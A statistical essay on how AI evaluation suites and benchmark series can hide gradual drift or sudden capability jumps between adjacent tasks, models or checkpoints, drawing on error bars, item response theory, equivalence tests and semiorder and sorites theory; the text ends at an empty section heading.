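# Whether evaluation suites can hide sudden capability jumps between adjacent tasks

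## What it would mean for a suite to hide a jump

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks, with rules for scoring them, that people use to measure what an AI model can do. Developers run suites on a model while they build it, and outside testers run them around the time of its release. Suites that many groups share are called benchmarks. Some suites arrange their tasks from easy to hard, so that testers can see how far a model gets. Testers also run the same suite on successive models to track progress. Either way, the result is a series of scores, which can mislead in two ways. Small changes can add up, so that neighbouring scores look similar while the first and last are far apart. Or a large change in capability can fall between two neighbouring points and barely affect the scores.

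Developers use such scores to make safety decisions. Google DeepMind, for example, tests its models on tasks that stand for dangerous skills, and a low result supports the argument that a model cannot do severe harm and needs no extra safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure. It also describes the company's assumption of "approximate continuity", which is that general AI capabilities will not leap ahead in one step as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. If the assumption holds, the company can try out its safeguards on one generation of models and correct the flaws before a much stronger generation arrives.

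Steady improvement in general capability does not guarantee steady improvement in each skill. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the overall trend as steady enough for institutions to plan around but leaves open whether single abilities arrive suddenly, so the two accounts are compatible. Safety testers usually want to know about a specific ability, such as whether a model can now break into a computer network, and they can't infer that from a steady overall trend.

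### Ability, success rate and score

An item is one question or task in a suite. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, uses "trial" for each attempt at a task and "grader" for the logic that marks the attempt. In the simplest case, a model tries every item once, the grader passes or fails each attempt, and the score is the share of passes, so a model that passes 45 of 60 items scores 75%.

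If the suite is run again, the score will probably change a little, because a model's output varies between runs. As Anthropic's guide points out, a model may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and may fail a task today that it passed yesterday. Its true success rate on an item is the share of attempts that would succeed if it made unlimited attempts under the same conditions. A tester sees only a few attempts, so the score estimates that rate with a margin of error that shrinks with more attempts.

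A benchmark score can estimate either accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark or accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. Two models can differ clearly on the exact questions and not on the wider population. Models can also get equal scores on two task sets with different patterns of success. In an example from *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets. On questions about small tables of data, the models answered any given question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether logical arguments were valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied less between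 questions.

Ability is even harder to infer from a score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, start from the classical model in educational testing, which treats a score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. They object that AI models also err in systematic ways. The wording of a question, the model's text-generation settings, and the material around the question can each push a score in one direction. Repeating a test removes random error but not these systematic errors. Graders can add errors too. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking task that their model Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

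A jump in ability, a jump in true success rate and a jump in score are separate events, and any of them can happen without the others. In this report, "jump" alone means a large change in true success rate between adjacent tasks in a stated order.

### Three orders of adjacency

A tester has to decide which tasks are neighbours before asking whether neighbours look alike. There are at least three ways to order the tasks.

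One approach is to hold the model fixed and order the tasks by difficulty, often measured by the time a skilled person needs. Bengio and colleagues report that the best models of 2025 succeeded on 80% of software tasks lasting 25 minutes and about half of those lasting just over two hours. Newer models have moved well past those lengths, but the figures still illustrate how success declines as tasks get longer. However, tasks that are similarly hard for people may not be similarly hard for a model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recounts an experiment in which 758 consultants worked with the help of a model. They did much better on tasks within the model's reach and worse on a task of similar difficulty beyond it. Ordered by difficulty for people, those tasks would be adjacent despite the sharp drop in performance between them. NIST's summary similarly reports that, on a set of hard science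 questions, the difficulty assigned by the question-writers was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 models.

Another way to measure a jump is to hold the task fixed and order the models by release date. The size of a step then depends on which releases the tester includes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a step of 0.56, or roughly a year of progress at the usual rate. Including OpenAI's o3, which was released between them and scores 2.51, splits that step into one of 0.42 and one of 0.14.

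Comparing models in release order also requires testing them all in the same way, which testers often fail to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation group METR in which prompts, tools and other ways of eliciting a model's abilities made more difference on certain tasks than the change in model version. Bengio and colleagues' own example of a sudden capability fits this concern rather well. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers, without any new training, once people prompted them to work step by step.

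The last is the order of checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. Adjacent checkpoints can be very close together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, reports sharp transitions within single training runs, even in measures that could change smoothly. Outsiders can rarely look for these transitions because they usually receive only the finished model.

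Whether a capability appears to jump can depend on whether results are ordered by training checkpoint, release or task difficulty. If a skill grows evenly across two hundred checkpoints and the developer releases only the last, anyone who sees only the releases will see one large step. Even if each new release does slightly better than its predecessor on every task, each may still succeed almost every time on one task and fail almost every time on the next hardest.

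### Drift and jump

A large difference between the two ends of a series can come from drift, meaning many small steps and no large one, or from a jump. Simple arithmetic determines how much we can infer from the ends alone.

A series of n + 1 tasks has n steps between adjacent tasks. If no step changes the true success rate by more than e, the total change from the first task to the last cannot exceed n × e, because it is the sum of the steps. So if the success rates at the two ends differ by D, at least one step must be D/n or larger. For example, a total change of 60 percentage points over ten steps requires at least one step of 6 points or more.

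That is all the ends can establish. Here are two imaginary ladders of eleven tasks, with a model's true success rate on each task in per cent:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 95 | 89 | 83 | 77 | 71 | 65 | 59 | 53 | 47 | 41 | 35 |
| Jump | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The drift ladder and the jump ladder both begin at 95 and finish at 35. The drift ladder drops 6 points in each of ten steps, while the jump ladder drops 60 points in one step and stays flat for the other nine. Mixed cases are possible, such as three drops of 20 points, and there is no formula for how large a step must be to count as a jump. The endpoints also don't put a useful upper limit on the largest step, because steps can go up as well as down. A series that finishes where it began may contain a steep fall and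 an equal recovery.

Suppose the margin of error for comparing two tasks is 8 points. Chance alone could then plausibly produce the difference between any two neighbours on the drift ladder. A tester who compares only neighbours may well find no clear change in ten comparisons in a row and miss a total fall of 60 points. The tester can easily avoid this by comparing the two ends of the ladder.

On the jump ladder, the same margin hides very little, because 60 points is far more than 8. Anyone who scores tasks 6 and 7 separately and well will see the difference. A tester would miss a jump that large only by doing something beyond measuring with modest error, such as leaving out the tasks beside it or reporting their scores only as part of an average.

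Adding intermediate tasks also affects drift and jumps differently. If a tester inserts a task halfway through a 6-point step of drift, the result will probably be two steps of about 3 points, each harder to detect than the original. If the tester inserts a task into the 60-point jump and the change really is abrupt, one of the two new steps will still be 60 points. If the 60 points instead break up into smaller steps, the jump was a product of wide spacing, so a claim that a series contains a jump applies only to the spacing tested.

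### How steep a step can be

How far should success fall from one task to the next? Most current work answers with the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that came to AI from the testing of people:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

P is the chance that a model succeeds on an item, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. P approaches 100% when ability is far above difficulty and zero when it is far below. The slope a, which testers also call discrimination, sets how quickly P changes around the halfway point. If a is small, each extra unit of ability there raises P by about a/4.

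Suppose two neighbouring tasks are one unit of difficulty apart and a model's ability lies midway between them. With a shallow slope of 0.25, the model succeeds on 53% of attempts at the easier task and 47% at the harder one, a gap of 6 points. With a steep slope of 2.8, it succeeds on 80% and 20%, a gap of 60 points. The spacing of the tasks is the same in both cases, so only the slope determines whether the formula gives a small gap or a large one.

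Slopes do vary that much in practice. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the curve to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that slopes differed by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark. Steep items separate models of nearly equal ability well, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains with an item whose slope is about 2.45. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), a flat curve implies that even some strong models failed the item.

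When items have different slopes, their curves can cross. For example, a model of ability 2 succeeds on 62% of attempts at an item with difficulty 0 and slope 0.25, but on 94% of attempts at a nominally harder item with difficulty 1 and slope 2.8. The order of tasks on a ladder, and therefore which tasks are neighbours, then depends on the model.

The figures from Bengio and colleagues give a rough idea of how quickly success falls as software tasks get longer. A logistic curve that passes through 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at about two hours has a slope near 0.6 per doubling of task length, so success should fall from 50% at about two hours to about 35% at four. This gradual decline is an average over many tasks, and success on individual tasks may change far more abruptly.

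Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, where the slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are at 2.09 and 2.65 on their scale. On a benchmark of difficulty 2.3, the score would rise from 45% to 59% between the two models if the slope were 1, and from 26% to 85% if it were 5. The gain in ability is the same in both cases, so a large jump in score is weak evidence of a large jump in ability unless the tester knows the slope.

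Using the curve to look for jumps is problematic because fitting it assumes a smooth change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that when an item divides the models perfectly into those that pass and those that fail, the best fit is a vertical step, and the estimated slope grows without limit. They limit such estimates by building in a preference for moderate slopes. This is sensible with so few models, but it means that a moderate fitted slope cannot rule out a sudden change.

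### Four ways of hiding

Sampling noise hides a jump when there are so few test attempts that chance differences between scores are as large as the jump itself. Averaging hides it when one skill improves sharply and the others don't. If one skill in twenty improves by 60 points, the mean rises by only 3. Some scoring rules can smooth away a real jump, while giving credit only for perfect answers can make steady improvement look like one. Gaps and ceilings in the task series hide a jump when no task is at the difficulty where it occurs. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, and a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, on which OpenAI's first GPT model and its much more capable successor, GPT-2, would both score zero.

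## How sampling noise makes neighbours look the same

Let p be a model's true success rate on some kind of task. A single attempt behaves like the toss of a weighted coin, scoring 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance, the average squared distance between the result and p, is p(1 − p). The variances of n independent attempts add up to n times that, and taking the average divides the total by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate:

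SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 attempts at a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many attempts.

A comparison of two scores contains two errors. If the models took separate items, the errors are independent and their variances add, so the gap between the scores is noisier than either score alone:

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Dividing the measured gap by this standard error gives z. If the true rates were equal, z would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, and testers conventionally call a gap with z outside that range "significant at 5%". The margin of error is therefore 1.96 standard errors of the gap, and two scores closer than that are indistinguishable in that comparison. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal.

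### Drift across five models

If five successive models score 40, 48, 56, 64 and 72%, each on its own set of 200 items, the standard error of the gap between neighbours is between 4.6 and 5.0 points. Each 8-point gap then has a z of about 1.6 or 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.1, so none of the four gaps is significant at 5%. The 32-point gap between the first and last models has a standard error of 4.7 and a z of 6.8, so chance would almost never produce it.

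If those scores were also the true rates, each test between neighbours would detect its gap a little over a third of the time, and all four would miss in at most about 15% of repetitions. Smaller steps are much harder to detect. If the same 32 points were spread over sixteen steps of 2 points, each test would give a significant result about 7% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing had changed.

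The tester doesn't need the two ends to notice the drift. Skipping a single model gives gaps of 16 points, with z above 3.

### A jump in ten attempts

Noise can also hide a jump, but only if the test is very small. Suppose a model succeeds on 9 of 10 attempts at one task and 5 of 10 at the next, a drop of 40 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, takes the total of 14 successes in 20 attempts as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly. There are 38,760 ways to choose which 14 attempts succeed. The first task gets nine or ten of the successes in 2,730 of them, and the second task does in another 2,730. The p-value is therefore 5,460/38,760, or about 0.14, which is too high to rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

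If the true success rates on two neighbouring tasks are 90% and 50%, ten attempts per task will usually miss the difference, since Fisher's exact test gives a significant result only about 30% of the time. Twenty attempts per task help a lot. At that sample size, 18 successes against 10 has a p-value of about 0.014.

The choice of test matters with only ten attempts per task. The z formula gives 2.2 for 9 against 5, which would count as significant, but it relies on the bell-shaped curve that averages approach as attempts accumulate, and ten attempts are too few for that. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that error bars based on this approximation are usually far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Fisher's test is conservative, so a tester with ten attempts per task should probably run more.

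Small tests can produce false jumps too. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a test on five coding tasks in which one configuration of an AI agent led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole lead came from a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After three more runs per configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared, because it had come from one unusually bad run by the other configuration.

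### How large a difference a test can find

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Testers often aim for 80%. A true gap of 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true one as often as above it. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors of the gap.

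For two models near a 50% success rate, tested on separate items, this gives:

| Items per model | Margin of error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6 | 28 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| 200 | 9.8 | 14 |
| 392 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 1,568 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 14,042 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The 8-point steps in the five-model example are well below the 14 points that 200 items can reliably detect, and many current suites are no larger. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that leading suites of agent tasks often have fewer than 1,000 items, and that Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models work in a command-line interface, has fewer than 100. Wang thinks people may accept such small suites because hard tasks are difficult to pass by guessing, but the usual statistics apply once models solve some of the tasks and fail others.

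### Why finding no difference does not show equality

Finding no significant difference shows only that chance could explain the gap. For the first two of the five models, the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 16 points. This is a range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, so the second model may be no better than the first or about 16 points better.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two models perform the same. The tester first declares a margin, m, below which a difference would not matter. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true gap is m or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −m or less. The models pass only if both hypotheses are rejected, which at the 5% level means that the whole 90% interval lies between −m and m. The first two models would fail at any margin below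 about 16 points. The test was too small to show either a difference or equivalence between them.

Developers who say two models perform equally well rarely meet this standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to run more cheaply, matched its original. In none of these cases had the developers declared a numerical margin in advance. In 128 of 145 comparisons where a compressed model's accuracy exactly equalled its original's, the two models still got different items right.

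Showing that two models are equivalent also takes many items. If their true success rates are equal and near 50%, an equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,700 separate items per model to reach 80% power, and more if the true rates differ.

Two scores can differ significantly and still count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 points between the two languages. All 12 models in the analysis passed the equivalence test, but tests on matched puzzles found significant differences of at most 4.8 points for four of them.

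However, every neighbouring pair in a series can pass an equivalence test even when the two ends are far apart. If each of the five imaginary models had taken 8,000 items, every neighbouring pair would usually pass an equivalence test at 10 points, and the ends would still be 32 points apart. A larger test makes each verdict more reliable, but the tolerated differences still add up. An ordering in which one thing ranks above another only when it exceeds it by more than a fixed amount is called a semiorder. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that its own equivalence results do not limit the slow build-up of small effects over repeated generations.

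### What narrows the margin

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought much of this machinery to AI evaluation from other sciences. At the time, papers commonly printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be chance. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, treats the items in a suite as a random sample from a much larger population of similar items. The variance of a score then has two parts:

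variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance between repeated answers) / n

Adding items reduces both parts. Asking each item K times and averaging the answers divides only the second part by K.

In Miller's example, two models answer the same 198 items once each, and the minimum detectable difference between their scores is 13.2 points. With ten answers per item, it falls to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, because the variation between items would remain. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 969 items even with no variation between repeated answers, and Miller suggests that new suites should contain at least 1,000.

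Both models in that example take the same items, which is itself a large saving. If two models find the same items hard, that shared difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts their results item by item. With separate items, one model may lead because it drew an easier set. For paired results, the standard error of the gap is:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. The more the models tend to fail the same items, the smaller the error.

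How much pairing items and averaging repeated answers help depends on the models. Wang measured this across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester ignores the pairing. Either method alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The combination works so well because variation between repeated answers was usually the larger part of the noise that remained after pairing.

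Pairing helps most when the models are nearly identical. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare a model with an optimised version of itself using McNemar's test, which discards every item that both models pass or both fail. If neither model is better, the remaining items should favour each about equally. When two such versions pass about half the items and disagree on a tenth of them, ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. The method detected losses as small as 0.3 points. Adjacent checkpoints from one training run are probably closer to this case than successive releases are.

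Wang compares checkpoints from two training runs that began from the same copy of a model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. Treating the runs as if they had faced separate items showed no meaningful difference between them. Pairing the items raised z to 1.7, and averaging each item's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging works for comparing two runs, but it is a poor way to look for a jump within one run because it would blur the jump.

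Miller advises against reducing sampling noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Doing so alters the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between items. It also doesn't remove all the randomness. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

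### What widens it

Related items carry less information than their number suggests, because models tend to get questions about the same passage, or versions of the same maths problem, right or wrong together. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error of a real model's score was about three times as large when the calculation accounted for this grouping.

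The effect can change whether a gap is statistically significant. In another of Miller's examples, two fictional models are 2.7 points apart on MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. If all 2,500 items were independent and the tester ignored the pairing, z would be about 2.1, which is significant. Miller groups the translations of each problem and pairs the models' results, and gets a z of about 1.6, which is not significant.

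Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary with the choice of items. Over repeated draws of 100 maths problems, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The textbook correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources. With ten problems per template and a ρ of 0.74, the factor is about 2.8. The actual increase was larger, about 3.5-fold, because the 100-template draws used a large share of the available templates, so their scores varied unusually little.

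Ordinary error bars did not show the problem. They were about equally wide in both designs, but with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. A handful of sources is too few to show how much other sources would differ, so Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the intervals accordingly. If the tasks at each level of a difficulty ladder come from one or two software projects, a drop in score between levels may reflect the projects as much as the difficulty.

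Making many comparisons also widens the margin. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons between equal models, so the chance of at least one over 36 independent comparisons is 84%. Holm's method, a common correction, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. Any corrected value that is lower than the one before it is raised to match.

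This correction can cancel the benefit of pairing. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired gap has about the same standard error as a single model's score. If the five imaginary models had all taken the same 200 items, each 8-point gap would then have a z of about 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.02, so all four neighbouring gaps would be significant before correction. But Holm's method multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by at least four, which raises it above 0.05, so none of the gaps would remain significant.

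### Nine models on MMLU

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper introducing a software library for such comparisons, applied these methods to a published ranking of nine older models by their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge with 14,042 questions. Accuracy ranged from 69.4% for Llama 3 8B to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The models' individual answers were not public, so Chandrahas built a list of 14,042 ones and zeros for each model that matched its accuracy. Chandrahas then compared all 36 pairs of models using an unpaired permutation test with Holm's correction. The test shuffles the results between two models many times and counts how often the shuffled gap in accuracy is at least as large as the real one.

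Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points, Llama 3 70B led Nemotron-4 340B by 1.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8. All three had the same corrected p-value, 0.065, because Holm's method carries a larger value forward to later comparisons. The other five gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.2 points, and each had a corrected p-value of 0.0036.

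Without the correction, each of the three close cases would have counted as significant, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 under the simple z formula. Chandrahas regards three as an upper limit on the number of such cases, since a paired test would probably find more differences. This limit holds only if the scores are comparable, and the published table does not establish that the same people tested all nine models in the same way.

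The gap between last place and first was 20.5 points, with a standard error under half a point (z of about 44). The three uncertain steps account for only 3.1 of those points, so a tester who compared only neighbours would still have seen most of the rise. Noise hides little in a suite of 14,042 items, but it could have hidden all eight steps in a suite of 100 tasks.

### Comparing with a fixed reference

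Drug regulators have long dealt with a similar problem. A "non-inferiority" trial aims to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If drug B passes against A, and C then passes against B, C could still be worse than A by more than that margin. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, calls this gradual loss of effectiveness "bio-creep". *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40% less effective than the original standard, each tested only against the one before. The migraine article recommends basing the margins partly on the original placebo trials.

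The equivalent for AI models is to keep an early model as a reference and compare every later one with it. For the five imaginary models, the results are:

| Model | Score | z against predecessor | z against first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | – |
| 2 | 48% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 56% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 72% | 1.7 | 6.8 |

Each model's score is too close to its predecessor's to tell them apart, but the difference from the first model is already clear by the third. The evidence for that difference gets stronger with each release because the gap to the first model keeps growing while the standard error stays about the same.

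Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, builds this into a procedure for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. An update must improve on the current version in at least one chosen respect. It also must not fall more than a set tolerance below a fixed earlier version on any ability the operator wants to protect. The reference version is fixed because small losses could otherwise add up over many accepted updates. When the operator replaces it, the procedure requires a direct comparison between the old and new references, so that losses already permitted still count. Lonkar has not tried the procedure on a real agent. The paper also concerns losses, whereas a safety tester usually worries about gains in dangerous skills, but the same arithmetic applies to gains.

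Slow drift takes time to show up against a fixed reference. With 200 separate items per model, the minimum detectable difference is 14 points, which a drift of 2 points per release takes seven releases to reach. The reference model's own score also enters every comparison, so if that score was high by chance, every later model will look worse than it should. Testing the reference more thoroughly than the other models reduces that risk.

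Testers cannot locate a change by comparing only the first and last tasks in a series, because those results look the same after a gradual drift as after a sudden jump. To tell the two apart, they have to compare neighbouring tasks, with enough attempts at each to detect a jump of the size that matters.

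## Models of margin of error in perception and knowledge

Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied series in which each item seems equal to the next but the two ends plainly differ. In such a series, "seems equal to" is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. "Taller than" is transitive, and theories of preference generally assumed that indifference was too. The economist Armstrong disputed this assumption in 1939, and Luce built a mathematical theory without it in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956).

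### Luce's coffee cups

*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) recounts Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five. The drinker can't taste a hundredth of a cube and is indifferent between each cup and the next, but still prefers cup 0 to cup 400. Luce took this to be evident, though real tasters may not behave so consistently.

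Psychologists call the smallest increase that a person can detect the just noticeable difference. Let f(x) be the sweetness of cup x and d a fixed just noticeable difference. Cup x then ranks above cup y only if:

f(x) > f(y) + d

This ordering is a semiorder. Two cups match if neither ranks above the other, which means that they differ by d or less. Three lines prove that matching is not transitive:

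1. Let f(x) = 0, f(y) = d and f(z) = 2d, where d is greater than zero.
2. The gap between x and y is d, and so is the gap between y and z, so x matches y and y matches z.
3. The gap between x and z is 2d, which is more than d, so z ranks above x.

"Ranks above" is still transitive, because two gaps of more than d add up to more than 2d.

In 1958 Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes reduced the definition to three conditions on the ranking itself, with no mention of f or d:

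- Nothing ranks above itself.
- If w ranks above x, and y ranks above z, then w ranks above z or y ranks above x.
- If w ranks above x, and x ranks above y, then anything else ranks below w or above y.

They proved that a ranking of finitely many things meets these conditions exactly when we can give each thing a number so that x ranks above y if and only if x's number exceeds y's by more than a fixed amount. Pairwise verdicts are therefore enough to check whether one scale and one margin could explain them all.

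Comparisons between AI models can fail this check. Suppose model A significantly outscores B, and B significantly outscores C, all on large tests, while model Z has answered only 20 items. Z may be indistinguishable from both A and C, which the last condition forbids. Tests of very different sizes can produce results that no single margin would explain. Luce's theory does let the just noticeable difference vary with the level of the quantity. This suits test scores, because chance errors are larger near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

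A drinker can distinguish two cups that taste the same by comparing each with a third. Suppose d is half a cube, or 50 steps. Cup 51 is then noticeably sweeter than cup 0 but not than cup 1, which shows that cups 0 and 1 differ. Van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness, tolerance and non-transitive entailment*, credits this indirect comparison to Luce and the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every neighbouring pair among the 401 cups has some third cup that separates it, so comparisons between distant cups are enough to recover the full order, even though all neighbours taste the same. The method depends on a perfectly sharp d, so it helps little when scores are noisy.

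### Matching cups and labelled cups

A chain of matches is strange but consistent. If cup i has sweetness i and d is 50, all 400 pairs of neighbouring cups match, and cup 400 is still sweeter than cup 0.

Labeling each cup "sweet" or "not sweet" creates a problem. Suppose cup 400 is sweet, cup 0 is not, and any cup that tastes the same as a sweet cup is also sweet. Cup 399 tastes the same as cup 400, so it is sweet. After 400 such steps, cup 0 is sweet too, which contradicts the assumption that it is not. This is the sorites paradox (from the Greek word for "heap"). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a one-day-old human is a child, and a human who is a child on one day is still a child on the next, so someone 36,500 days old, or about 100 years, is a child.

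The two chains differ because only sweetness can change a little at every step. The label has just two values, so if the labels at the ends differ, at least one neighbouring pair must have different labels. Anyone who rejects the rule that matching cups share a label therefore seems to accept that a hundredth of a sugar cube can turn coffee from not sweet to sweet. Most people find that hard to believe, so the argument still counts as a paradox rather than just a bad argument.

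Developers could reason in the same way. Suppose the developer of the five imaginary models, whose scores rose from 40% to 72%, decides that the first needs no extra safeguards, and then exempts each new model because it is indistinguishable from its predecessor. The developer will end up exempting the model that scored 72%, even though it is clearly distinguishable from the first.

Van Rooij's own solution fits this case well. It keeps the rule that matching things share a label, which most theorists reject, and drops the assumption that the rule's conclusions can be chained without limit. On this view, a developer might reasonably treat one new model like its predecessor, but that conclusion wouldn't justify exempting the next model, or the one after that.

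### Halpern's robot

Judgments of sameness can be intransitive even when the perceptions behind them are not. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, shows this with a robot that tastes coffee through a sensor that measures sugar in units of ten grains. If the sensor worked perfectly, it would read 0 for cups with 0 to 9 grains, 1 for cups with 10 to 19, and so on. Cups with the same reading would then form separate groups, and the robot would tell 9 grains from 10 every time.

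Halpern then adds an error of up to 4 grains. A cup with n grains can now give any whole-number reading between these two limits, where the brackets mean rounding down:

⌊(n − 4) / 10⌋ and ⌊(n + 4) / 10⌋

For a few cups, the possible readings are:

| Grains of sugar | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 |
| 13 | 0 or 1 |
| 15 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 or 2 |
| 24 | 2 |
| 25 | 2 |

The robot can read a cup with 6 grains as 0 on one tasting and 1 on the next. If it reported every difference in readings as a difference in sweetness, it would sometimes call a cup sweeter than an identical one. Halpern therefore has it report two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by no more than one.

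That rule makes the robot's reports of equality intransitive. Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains always give readings of 0, 1 and 2. The robot reports the 5-grain cup as equal to the 15-grain cup, and the 15-grain cup as equal to the 25-grain cup, but it reports the 5-grain and 25-grain cups as different. Sameness of reading is still transitive, because if one tasting gives the same reading as a second, and the second gives the same reading as a third, then the first and third readings are also the same.

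The rule also doesn't amount to a fixed margin in grains. Cups up to 2 grains apart always count as equal. Beyond that, the verdict can depend on where the cups fall relative to the sensor's units and on luck. Cups with 13 and 16 grains can read 0 and 2, so the robot may report them as different, although it never separates 5 grains from 15. Only a gap of at least 28 grains guarantees a report of a difference. (Halpern gives the figure as 18, but cups with 6 and 24 grains can read 1 and 2.)

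A benchmark score is like the sensor's reading. Having exactly the same score is transitive, and intransitivity appears only when a tester treats scores within a margin of error as indistinguishable. Doing so is sensible for the same reason as the robot's rule, because otherwise a model tested twice would often seem to differ from itself.

Halpern explains the sorites paradox along similar lines. Whether a person calls a pile of sand a heap depends on the pile and on the person's state of mind, which includes how many times someone has already asked. People who hear that removing one grain can't turn a heap into a non-heap probably imagine being asked for the first time. Someone who has just called a pile a heap is unlikely to change that answer one grain later, so the claim seems true. Halpern suspects that people behave this way but doesn't test it. Over thousands of questions, people must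 change their answer at some point, but that point can vary between people and between occasions.

### Williamson's margin-for-error principle

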